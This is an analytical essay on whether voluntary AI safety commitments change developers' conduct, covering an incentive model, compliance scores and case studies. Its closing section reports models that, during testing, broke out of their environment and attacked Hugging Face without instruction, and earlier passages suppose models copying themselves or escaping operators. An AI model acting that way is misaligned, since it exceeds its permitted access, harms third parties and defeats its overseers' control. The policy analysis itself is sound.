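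Law professors Gary Marchant and Kenneth Abbott make the fullest case that guidance changes what developers do, though neither thinks soft law is better than regulation. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls soft law a "second best" that is often "the only game in town", because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules and raises problems that no existing agency handles. He argues that a promise no court enforces can still change conduct if somebody else imposes consequences for breaking it.

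### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple model helps to show what that argument requires. Suppose the company that hosts the letter firm's language model has promised to let outside testers examine each new model before release. Keeping the promise has a cost, *c*. The testers take up staff time, and the launch slips by three weeks while a rival is already selling. There is also a direct benefit, *r*, because the testers may find a fault before a hospital does. If the company breaks the promise, there is a chance *q* that somebody notices, and the company then suffers a loss *L* in customers, staff or reputation. It keeps the promise when

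*r* + *qL* > *c*

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

| Situation | *c* | *r* | *q* | *L* | *r* + *qL* | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 6 | Breaks the promise |
| Outsiders are likelier to notice a breach | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 40 | 12 | Keeps it |
| Rivals keep the same promise, so delay costs less | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 6 | Keeps it |

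With the other starting values unchanged, the company would also keep its promise if the direct benefit rose above 6 or the loss rose above 80. Because the loss *L* is multiplied by *q*, the chance of being found out, even a loss that would ruin the company does little to deter it if it expects nobody to find out.

Guidance can change what a developer does only when caution has some downside for that developer. If *r* alone is greater than *c*, the company would have let the testers in anyway, and the guidance has had no effect. If Huang were right that safety and innovation never conflict, every developer would be in this position and the White House pledge would have been unnecessary.

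The supporters describe four ways in which guidance could change these quantities.

### An argument inside the company

The first way guidance works is through employees. Suppose a safety engineer at the model host wants the three weeks for outside testing. If her chief executive has signed a promise to test, she can point to it instead of setting only her own judgement against the sales plan. The manager who wants to skip the tests then has to explain why to the legal department and the press office.

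Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012) studied eleven voluntary schemes in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, and note that companies have the managerial authority to put norms into practice and reward employees who follow them. Executives may also come to believe in the norms. *Soft law 2.0* lists practical ways to support this, such as training, a budget, a committee, or a "champion" who takes responsibility for the subject.

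This channel mainly raises *r*, because managers start to count benefits they had overlooked, such as keeping safety staff who might otherwise resign. It can also raise *q*, because employees see breaches that outsiders can't. This is one reason the Paris governments' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers could matter.

Abbott and his co-authors give an example from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, a think-tank, wrote guidelines to discourage machines that copy themselves without human control. When General Dynamics studied designs for self-copying machines for NASA, in a report published in 2004, it took care to propose designs consistent with the guidelines. The guidelines seem to have influenced the engineers even though they were non-binding. But nobody could yet build such machines, so the company had to give up very little to follow them.

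Employees can also fail to persuade their company. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that staff concerns about the cyber-security of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

### A common standard

A three-week delay is most expensive for a developer when its competitors do not wait. If all the developers make the same promise and keep it, each loses fewer customers by being careful, so this channel lowers *c*. Abbott and colleagues observe that like-minded companies may form "clubs" with stricter standards than the rest of their industry.

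In the model, this creates two self-sustaining situations. If every company expects its rivals to skip the tests, testing costs 10 and they all skip it. If every company expects its rivals to test, testing costs 5 and they all test. The companies are equally virtuous in both cases and differ only in what they expect of each other. Signing a commitment publicly alongside competitors is one way to change those expectations, which is perhaps the best argument for holding summits.

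However, some of the biggest AI companies may not sign. Suppose the cost falls linearly from 10 to 5 as the share of the competition that keeps the promise rises from 0 to 100%. At the original values of *r*, *q* and *L*, the company keeps its promise only if more than 80% of its competition does too. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign in Paris, so a company that did could reasonably doubt that its competitors would be as cautious.

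Companies also need to know which standard is the common one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes soft-law efforts as so numerous that they overlap and compete. According to *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025), a start-up that makes a medical-diagnosis model may not know which document takes precedence and may settle for the least that any of them requires.

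In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask the UN to combine the OECD, G7, Seoul and UNESCO texts with existing technical standards into a common safety baseline. They also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. They note that several AI chief executives were by then calling publicly for slower development. A company that wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do, has good reason to make such a call.

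Voluntary texts have converged before. In 2007, DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials. Four years later, the International Organization for Standardization adopted a standard expressly modelled on it. People had downloaded the framework about 10,000 times by then, but Abbott and colleagues found little public information about what it had changed in practice.

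### Something to hold the company to

A text also gives outsiders a standard to judge developers by. A journalist who learns that the model host skipped outside testing has a much better story if its chief executive signed a promise in front of a president than if the company never said it would test. A hospital can ask the letter firm whether its model host has kept the promise, and an insurer can put the question on its application form. These people raise *q* by looking for breaches and *L* by reacting to them.

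Marchant suggests that insurers could refuse liability cover to companies without a suitable programme for managing AI risks, as some did in nanotechnology, and that business partners could insist on certification. Courts and consumer-protection agencies might use voluntary standards too.

The best example in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) is stem-cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a top journal must show that they follow agreed research standards. This works well because the journal requires the evidence before it grants publication, which scientists value. In the model's terms, *q* is fairly high and *L* is a large part of a career.

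No one has quite the same influence over a frontier developer. The letter firm could threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the model host would hardly notice. A large insurer or a national health service would have more influence, if it chose to use that influence.

The wording also matters, because outsiders can spot a breach more easily when a company has promised to publish its test results than when it has promised to test "where appropriate". Abbott and colleagues warn that pressure from consumers, investors and campaigners is often unreliable and can shift suddenly when another issue draws public attention.

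### Learning before legislating

Finally, governments can use voluntary programmes to get a better idea of what a law should require. They ask companies for information and see which tests and reports are useful. *Nanotechnology and soft law* (Technology Law Source, 2012) summarises an essay by Timothy Malloy, a law professor at UCLA, who calls this the "precursive" function of soft law. According to the Gulf study, soft-law texts also help to train the lawyers, auditors and engineers who would enforce later rules.

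This channel may change nothing in the model at first. Over time, better tests raise *q*, and companies that learn cheaper ways to be careful face a lower *c*. But the prospect of a law can raise *L* straight away if companies believe that broken promises will bring one, whether or not governments later pass it. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation.

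A voluntary programme can give the government useful information even if it doesn't change what companies do. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they handled and, if willing, to produce new safety data. Abbott and colleagues report that 31 companies supplied existing information, on 132 materials. Only four joined the part that involved producing new data. About 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market went unreported.

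The agency did learn more about the industry, including that most companies would not test their materials voluntarily. It closed the programme after two years and turned to more traditional ways of gathering data. That finding was useful, but two years is a long time to wait for one in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### What the supporters concede

Marchant calls the lack of enforcement the "Achilles' heel" of soft law. He accepts that responsible companies tend to comply while others don't, that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that some companies use voluntary codes to look as if they are dealing with a problem. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they were carried out. The collection ends in 2019, so it includes the OECD principles but none of the summit texts.

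The record in nanotechnology was no better. Abbott and colleagues found that none of the eleven schemes they studied included significant monitoring or gave companies strong incentives to comply, and they expected the schemes' effect to be modest. They also criticise standards that help a company to reach a safety target but let it choose the target, a criticism that fits the Seoul commitments. And they warn that voluntary schemes may favour large companies, which, unlike the fifteen-person letter firm, have staff to gather data and negotiate with officials.

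Marchant concedes that guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making products compatible, and that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. Keeping the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model could hurt profits a great deal. So even by its supporters' account, soft law is weakest when being careful would hurt a developer most, which may be when the public most needs it to work.

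### What would show them wrong

Some of these claims are testable. If guidance gives employees an argument, then emails, minutes and the accounts of former staff should show people citing it, and sometimes winning. If records from several companies showed that nobody had mentioned Seoul or Hiroshima when deciding on a release, the first channel would probably not exist.

The argument about common standards would be weaker if signatories dropped their precautions as soon as a rival released a stronger model, or if companies that signed behaved no differently from similar companies that didn't. Researchers have begun to compile records that allow such comparisons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on thirty indicators, using public information up to the end of 2024.

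If outside pressure works, companies should also be more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check than promises that cost about the same but that outsiders can't check. If there is no such difference, *q* matters less than the supporters think. Their case would be weaker still if journalists exposed clear breaches but customers renewed their contracts and insurers charged the same premiums. *L* would then be close to zero, and better monitoring would not help.

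The claim that governments learn from voluntary guidance is the hardest to refute, because an official can always say that a programme was instructive. But a government that had learned something should be able to name a test it adopted, or a reporting rule it dropped, because of what happened under that guidance. If no government can do so after several years of summits, supporters should give up this part of their case.

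## The case that guidance changes little

Late in 2026, several critics called for more than voluntary AI promises. The French group CeSIA said the Paris declaration lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded to the White House pledge by saying that the only way to reduce AI's harms was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" (quoted in Duball). In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, the engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) wrote that he did not trust the industry to police itself, however sincere its intentions.

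CeSIA had explained its objection more fully in a newsletter after the New Delhi summit in February. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* called voluntary principles "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". CeSIA wants a counterpart for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends out inspectors. The new body would set limits that no developer may cross and check compliance.

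CeSIA's phrase hints at bad faith. But the sceptics' five main arguments work just as well if everyone who signed meant it.

### Wording too vague to breach

The signatories of the Paris declaration agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations", according to the copy on Government.nl. Suppose the company whose model the letter firm rents tests a new model and finds that it can break into the records systems most hospitals use. Hospitals would want to know this, but so would attackers, so the company could reasonably call the finding sensitive. It could then keep its commitment by publishing only that the model is good at summarising X-ray reports. Nobody has the authority to decide which findings are sensitive, so it is hard to imagine how a company could breach this clause except by publishing nothing at all.

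The need for consensus only partly explains why these statements are weak. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted Jessica Galissaire, who knows this kind of diplomacy, as saying that agreement among so many countries often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The columnist Parmy Olson thought the summit's statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. But only nine states signed the declaration of November 2026, yet its clause on publishing findings is also loosely worded.

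Supporters can reply that governments can sharpen vague wording later. The idea that a company should be ready to pause went from a British suggestion to a promise by sixteen companies in about six months. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the think-tank CFG urged governments to go further and set shared risk thresholds, starting with interim ones and updating them as the science improved, but governments have not done so. Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), but the United States and China are both members, so the wording may well become looser.

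Companies can also make a clause more precise through their own practice. If six signatories publish their results on hacking and a seventh withholds its own as sensitive, readers will notice. This is probably the better reply, but it depends on someone publishing first.

### Nobody checks

The Seoul companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the February 2025 summit in Paris. In principle, the promise was easy to check, because it had a fixed deadline and many of the governments that cared whether the companies kept it would be at the summit. The French hosts could have read out a list of the companies that had published a framework.

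The governments wrote in their final statement at the Paris summit, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, that they "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in his RUSI article that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the companies' frameworks in hotels around Paris.

Outside researchers and campaigners read the frameworks and scored them anyway. They didn't need permission or an inspector, because the companies had promised to publish the frameworks.

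That reply works only for what companies publish. A framework may describe a test, but only people inside the company can see whether anyone ran it properly. Duball reports that *The New York Times* saw emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing, and that the testing then lacked appropriate security checks. The public learned this from the newspaper after the breach at Hugging Face.

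The White House pledge calls for independent audits, which could fill this gap. But when President Trump presented the pledge, he told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to get into the models because they were so complex. If auditors get in and publish what they find, this argument will lose much of its force. The voluntary schemes in nanotechnology are a discouraging precedent, though, since none of them included significant monitoring.

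### Companies sign what they already do

The guidelines that eighteen governments' cyber-security agencies issued in 2023 advise companies to protect their model weights with standard security practice. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model already has a strong reason to do that. AppleInsider called the guidelines a wish list when they came out and predicted that developers "already keenly aware of the need for security" would ignore them.

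AppleInsider gave no evidence about any particular company, but its suspicion is reasonable for the largest ones, such as Google. It is less reasonable for most of the guidelines' intended readers, companies like the letter firm, which may never have heard of prompt injection.

Even if a company promises only what it already does, the promise may prevent backsliding. Suppose the letter firm's model host requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Two years later, the engineers complain that the rule takes them an hour a day, and a new head of research wants to drop it. If the company has publicly promised to keep the rule, it will have to explain the change to journalists and customers, who would otherwise never hear about it.

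Such a promise would have no visible effect when a company signs it, but it might have a large effect later, if the company comes under pressure to cut costs or move faster. A researcher who compared companies just before and just after they signed would miss this. A better test would be whether, among companies under such pressure, signatories kept more of their precautions than non-signatories did.

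### The most expensive promise

A company can easily keep the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model while its models are too weak to reach the limit it has set. The promise becomes harder to keep once a model is capable enough to reach that limit, because that model is probably also the most valuable thing the company has built, and rivals may be only months behind.

This makes the companies' record hard to interpret. If a company kept its promise for three years while no model came near the limit, that is very little evidence of what it would do when one does.

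Fauchet argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them," he writes. At least one case supports him. CeSIA, citing *TIME* magazine, reports that competitive pressure led Anthropic to give up its pledge never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures. Anthropic made that pledge on its own, separately from the Seoul commitments, but the two are similar in content. By Duball's account, Anthropic's chief executive has also been the most vocal advocate among developers for slowing down. If competition led even this company to drop a safety pledge, it could presumably lead others to do the same.

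One reply is that companies should make commitments together. Fauchet describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to agree on common limits to what their models can do, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. In February, CeSIA noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all spoken in favour of some kind of international oversight or shared standards.

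These statements may be sincere, but a company might also make them to get credit for supporting a limit it expected someone else to refuse. One way to test their sincerity would be to ask each company to sign a limit that takes effect only when its named rivals have signed too. A company that wants a common limit would risk little by signing, since the limit would not bind it if the rivals refused.

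Fauchet is less hostile to voluntary agreement than his title suggests. He wants the leading companies to agree first on limits and a way to verify them, then take that agreement to the government of every country where companies are building advanced AI.

### The ones who stay out

The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". If a developer that didn't sign discovered that one of its models had copied itself to a server outside the company, nothing in the declaration would lead it to warn anyone. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer are outside the arrangement, so any warnings would cover only part of the industry.

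Important governments also decline to sign, as the United States and the UK did in Paris in 2025. CeSIA partly blames the Trump administration for the weakness of the New Delhi text, because Michael Kratsios, one of its officials, had repeated that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Fauchet thinks that if the United States accepts guardrails while China, Europe and others follow different rules or none, the effort is "symbolic at best".

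The harm from developers who don't follow the guidance depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five developers can each build a model that would help someone make a dangerous virus. If four don't release theirs and the fifth sells its model to anyone, someone who wants to make the virus will use the fifth, and the restraint of the other four achieves almost nothing.

Loss of control differs from misuse because every developer's model adds a risk of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five models has an independent 1% chance per year of escaping its operators. The chance of at least one escape is then about 4.9%. If four developers cut their own risk to 0.1% and the fifth does nothing, the chance falls to about 1.4%. Guidance that only some developers sign could therefore reduce the risk of accidents substantially, provided that signing changes what the signatories do, but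 could do much less to reduce misuse.

Declining to sign a declaration is also weak evidence of carelessness. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that Britain agreed with much of the declaration it had just declined to sign. Even CeSIA does not think everyone has to join at once; it wrote in February that an American veto "doesn't prevent other countries from moving forward".

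The effect of these texts is also hard to measure because careful companies find it easiest to sign. Signatories may therefore behave better than other companies even if signing changed nothing.

### Useless or harmful

The five arguments suggest that guidance is more or less useless, in which case governments have wasted only some diplomats' time. Some sceptics go further and say guidance does harm, because the public and legislators see a signed declaration and think somebody is dealing with the matter.

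Neither conclusion follows from the other. Guidance could change no company's conduct and still mislead nobody. It could also improve conduct a little and still do harm overall, for example if the White House pledge led to a few modest audits but also led Congress to delay a stricter law for three years.

To show that guidance is useless, a sceptic would need evidence that signatories and similar non-signatories behave alike, even after the promise becomes hard to keep. To show that it does harm, they would need evidence about voters and legislators.

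Polls so far give little support to the claim of harm, because respondents do not sound reassured. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay poll, carried out for the group, in which 42% of French respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time, and nearly eight in ten favoured international agreements. In the United States, Fauchet notes, 71% of adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. Among those under 30, the figure was 73%, up from 61% two years earlier.

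But people who worry about AI can still believe that governments have the worst risks under control. On 24 September 2026, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA and two other groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Six weeks later, the Paris signatories agreed on no such limit. Someone who heard only that presidents and AI executives had signed a declaration on safety could easily think they had agreed on one. Researchers could test this by showing half of a large group a news story about the declaration and the other half an unrelated story, then asking everyone how urgently the country needs an AI law.

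The best evidence that voluntary pledges delay laws would be votes, speeches or private notes in which legislators gave a pledge as a reason to wait. The American case suggests such a delay, but the evidence is unclear. Duball calls the White House pledge a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. But Congress was already at an impasse, which House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed on "elusive" consensus and technical progress that had made earlier proposals obsolete. If Congress would have passed nothing anyway, the pledge did not delay a law.

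### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and sceptics agree that most of the wording is loose and that no court will enforce it. They disagree about four matters of fact:

1. **Do companies keep their promises?** Supporters expect them to keep most of the clear ones. Sceptics expect them to keep the cheap ones and drop or rewrite the rest.
2. **Does reporting make companies' conduct visible?** If a company's reports contain only what it chooses to tell, outsiders may be no better at spotting a breach than they were before.
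3. **Would companies have acted the same way anyway?** Even a perfect record of kept promises would not settle this.
4. **Does guidance lead to law or delay it?** A text that changed no company's conduct could still be valuable if it became the first draft of a good statute, and harmful if it gave legislators an excuse not to write one.

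## Whether companies have kept their promises

Researchers have checked, one by one, the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments that July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. This was a national pledge, but it covers much of the same ground as the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, such as testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and publishing their limitations.

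### How the White House pledge became a score

The White House text is three pages long and doesn't specify what would count as keeping a commitment. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues wrote their own tests, one for each of 30 verbatim excerpts from the text. They then checked whether each of the sixteen companies had published enough to pass each test, for a total of 480 yes-or-no judgements.

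The team used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. For tests that concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement. The team blames much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

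One of the 30 tests concerns theft by employees. The companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program" for their model weights, as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers checked only whether a company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic passed because its safety policy mentions an insider-risk programme. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to other businesses, but it scored zero because the researchers found no clear sign that it uses such detection for its own AI. OpenAI also scored zero.

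The test left out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, which outsiders could hardly have checked. The point Anthropic scored therefore shows that the company says it has a programme, but not that the programme would catch anyone.

### What the scores show

The companies passed 53% of the tests on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

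| What the companies promised | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team their models | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
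| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The labelling score is misleadingly high because companies whose models produce neither sound nor images automatically got full marks. Excluding the labelling commitment lowers the overall average to about 47%.

The score for protecting weights, by contrast, probably understates what companies do. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. (The paper's summary gives the score as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that has zero in one place and full marks in another. Either figure is the lowest of the eight.) Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all, and companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company passed each of the three tests,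 so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not proof that a company did nothing. The companies never promised to publish evidence for seven of the eight commitments. The eighth was to report publicly, so silence there comes much closer to a broken promise. The companies' reports were supposed to include the safety evaluations they had conducted, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met that requirement. The other eleven may have withheld their results or run no such evaluations. Some could also argue that the pledge didn't cover their models, since it applied only to models more powerful than earlier ones.

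A pass can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

These scores date from when the flagship models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both companies have since released far more capable models. The scores still suggest that companies don't simply ignore voluntary pledges, but also that signing one publicly isn't enough to ensure a company keeps it. Sixteen companies made the same promises to the President of the United States, and the best score, based on the public record, was about six times the worst.

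### Who published a framework after Seoul

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework that sets limits on severe risks, and four more companies joined later. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The table is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

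| | Signed at Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing AI policies, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If neither counts, ten of the original sixteen companies, and twelve of all twenty, kept their promise.

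Most of the twelve seem to have been on time or only slightly late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025, a month after the deadline. xAI was the clearest latecomer. Its framework appears as a draft in an early copy of METR's list, and the finished version came later.

Nine months later, in December 2025, METR still counted twelve companies, so none of the eight missing ones had published a framework. The count in late 2026 is the same unless one of them has published since. Some of the eight could say that they have no frontier model to assess, which is a fair answer for a company that has fallen far behind the leaders. That answer would be odd from Mistral, which signed the Paris declaration on frontier models in November 2026. Google and Meta published their frameworks but did not sign the Paris declaration. Whether a company signs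 a new text is evidently a poor guide to whether it has kept its earlier promises.

Most of the sixteen companies published a framework, but fewer published one that contained everything they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the documents with the Seoul text nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

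### What reviewers think of the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute has graded the leading companies repeatedly, so readers can track them over time. Its reviewers are not neutral, since several share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk, and the grades cover much more than frameworks. The grades are still useful because the reviewers explain their objections, which anyone can check against the published policies.

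The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* gave failing grades to two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek. It concluded that a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards, and took this as a sign that voluntary pledges were inadequate.

By December, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had assessed the newer frameworks in more detail. They called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive, but thought that it set the level of risk at which it required safety measures too high and left unclear who would make the decision. They credited xAI's framework with numerical thresholds, but noted that it covered few risks and did not specify what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

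Only some of these criticisms amount to a broken promise. Each company that made the Seoul commitments chooses its own thresholds, so Meta was free to set a high one, even if that was unwise. The criticism of xAI is more serious. According to a summary of the commitments by the law firm Freshfields, a framework has to describe the steps a company will take to keep its models from exceeding the thresholds. A framework that sets numerical thresholds without saying what the company will do about them leaves out something xAI promised to include.

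Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its failing grade means the reviewers judged its safety practices poor, not that it broke a promise.

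Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies that decide in private what is safe for everybody. The argument has some merit as a point about concentration of power, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no framework, since Meta has also released models for download and wrote one. Mistral was also one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers could judge it only on public material.

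### Google and the missing safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said was well ahead of its rivals. TIME reports that Google then published no detailed information on safety tests for more than a month. A company such as the letter firm could have moved its hospital tool to the new model in the first week without being able to read what Google had found about the model's dangers.

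In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The dispute is over the promise to be publicly transparent about how a company carries out its commitments. Fortune (2025) had raised the issue in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, told Fortune that Google had also promised this kind of reporting to the White House in 2023, and again when it agreed to follow the G7 code.

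The lawmakers also complained about Google's handling of outside testing. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI safety institute, but it would not tell Fortune whether it had done so this time. It later said the institute had received the model, but only after the release.

Google called the accusation that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", and a spokesperson later told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter* reports that Google published a simplified six-page model card, a summary of the model and its tests, three weeks after a release it had labelled a "preview". One expert on AI governance called the card "meager".

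Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its promise. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House pledge sets a deadline for publishing information about a model, so a late report still counts, and the Seoul companies agreed to involve governments in testing only "as appropriate". But safety reports are mainly useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and millions of them could already use this one. Calling a release a preview doesn't change what the model can do. Google seems to have broken the promise in spirit, and the loose wording made it easy to do so while still complying with the text.

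The lawmakers apparently saw the same weakness. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to give a specific timeline for its safety evaluations. With those two additions, anyone could have settled the dispute by checking the dates.

Google's record also shows how quickly a good score can go out of date. Google passed six of the seven tests on public reporting in the White House study. Wang and colleagues based those scores on an earlier Gemini model and on documents up to the end of 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro less than three months later.

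### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The July 2026 reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Axios reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

The relevant Seoul clause is the promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. A company that raises a threshold and publicly explains why has still kept that promise, even if the new threshold is far too high. A policy that drops the pause altogether is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text, which does not make the pause optional. "Weakened or dropped" covers both cases, so the reviewers' finding does not by itself show that all four companies are in breach.

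Axios carried no reply from any of the four. CeSIA reported in February 2026 that competitive pressure had led Anthropic to drop its pledge. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy the same month, according to METR's *Published company policies*, which lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised, and whether it is more or less than last year, now has to compare nine documents. Frequent revision isn't suspicious in itself, since the science changes quickly.

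The reviewers showed that companies had loosened their policies. To prove harm, somebody would still have to show that a company had released a model that its old policy would have stopped.

The reviewers also objected to the growing use of commercial AI by armed forces, which several companies had once broadly prohibited. Lifting those bans did not break any international promise, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the Hiroshima code rules out military work. The companies had set the bans themselves and could lift them without outside approval.

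### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nobody had instructed them to break in. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

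The warnings before the break-in came from two employees who thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the *New York Times* report, executives wanted to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no further security measures.

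OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises that it needs to move faster, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Chief research officer Mark Chen gave a fuller defence to *MIT Technology Review*, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chen called the break-ins accidents during tests of experimental models. Chen said the known cases came from a single cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI has since abandoned. The company now monitors all its training runs, not only its deployed models, as before.

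The *New York Times* report does not accuse OpenAI of breaking any particular clause, and it is hard to find one that fits. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to protect their unreleased weights, but nobody stole any weights. They promised to test models before release, and OpenAI was still testing. They also promised not to develop a model if its risks stay above the company's own threshold, but an outsider cannot tell from the break-in alone whether these models had crossed it.

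The closest match is the commitment, listed by Freshfields, to keep internal accountability and governance frameworks under review and to assign sufficient resources to them. If the employees' account is accurate, executives heard that monitoring was inadequate and put the release date ahead of fixing it. Most people would call that a failure of governance. OpenAI could answer that it had channels for complaints and that "sufficient" is a matter of opinion. But Chen's own account described the company's testing procedure as flawed, which makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it supervised the procedure well enough.

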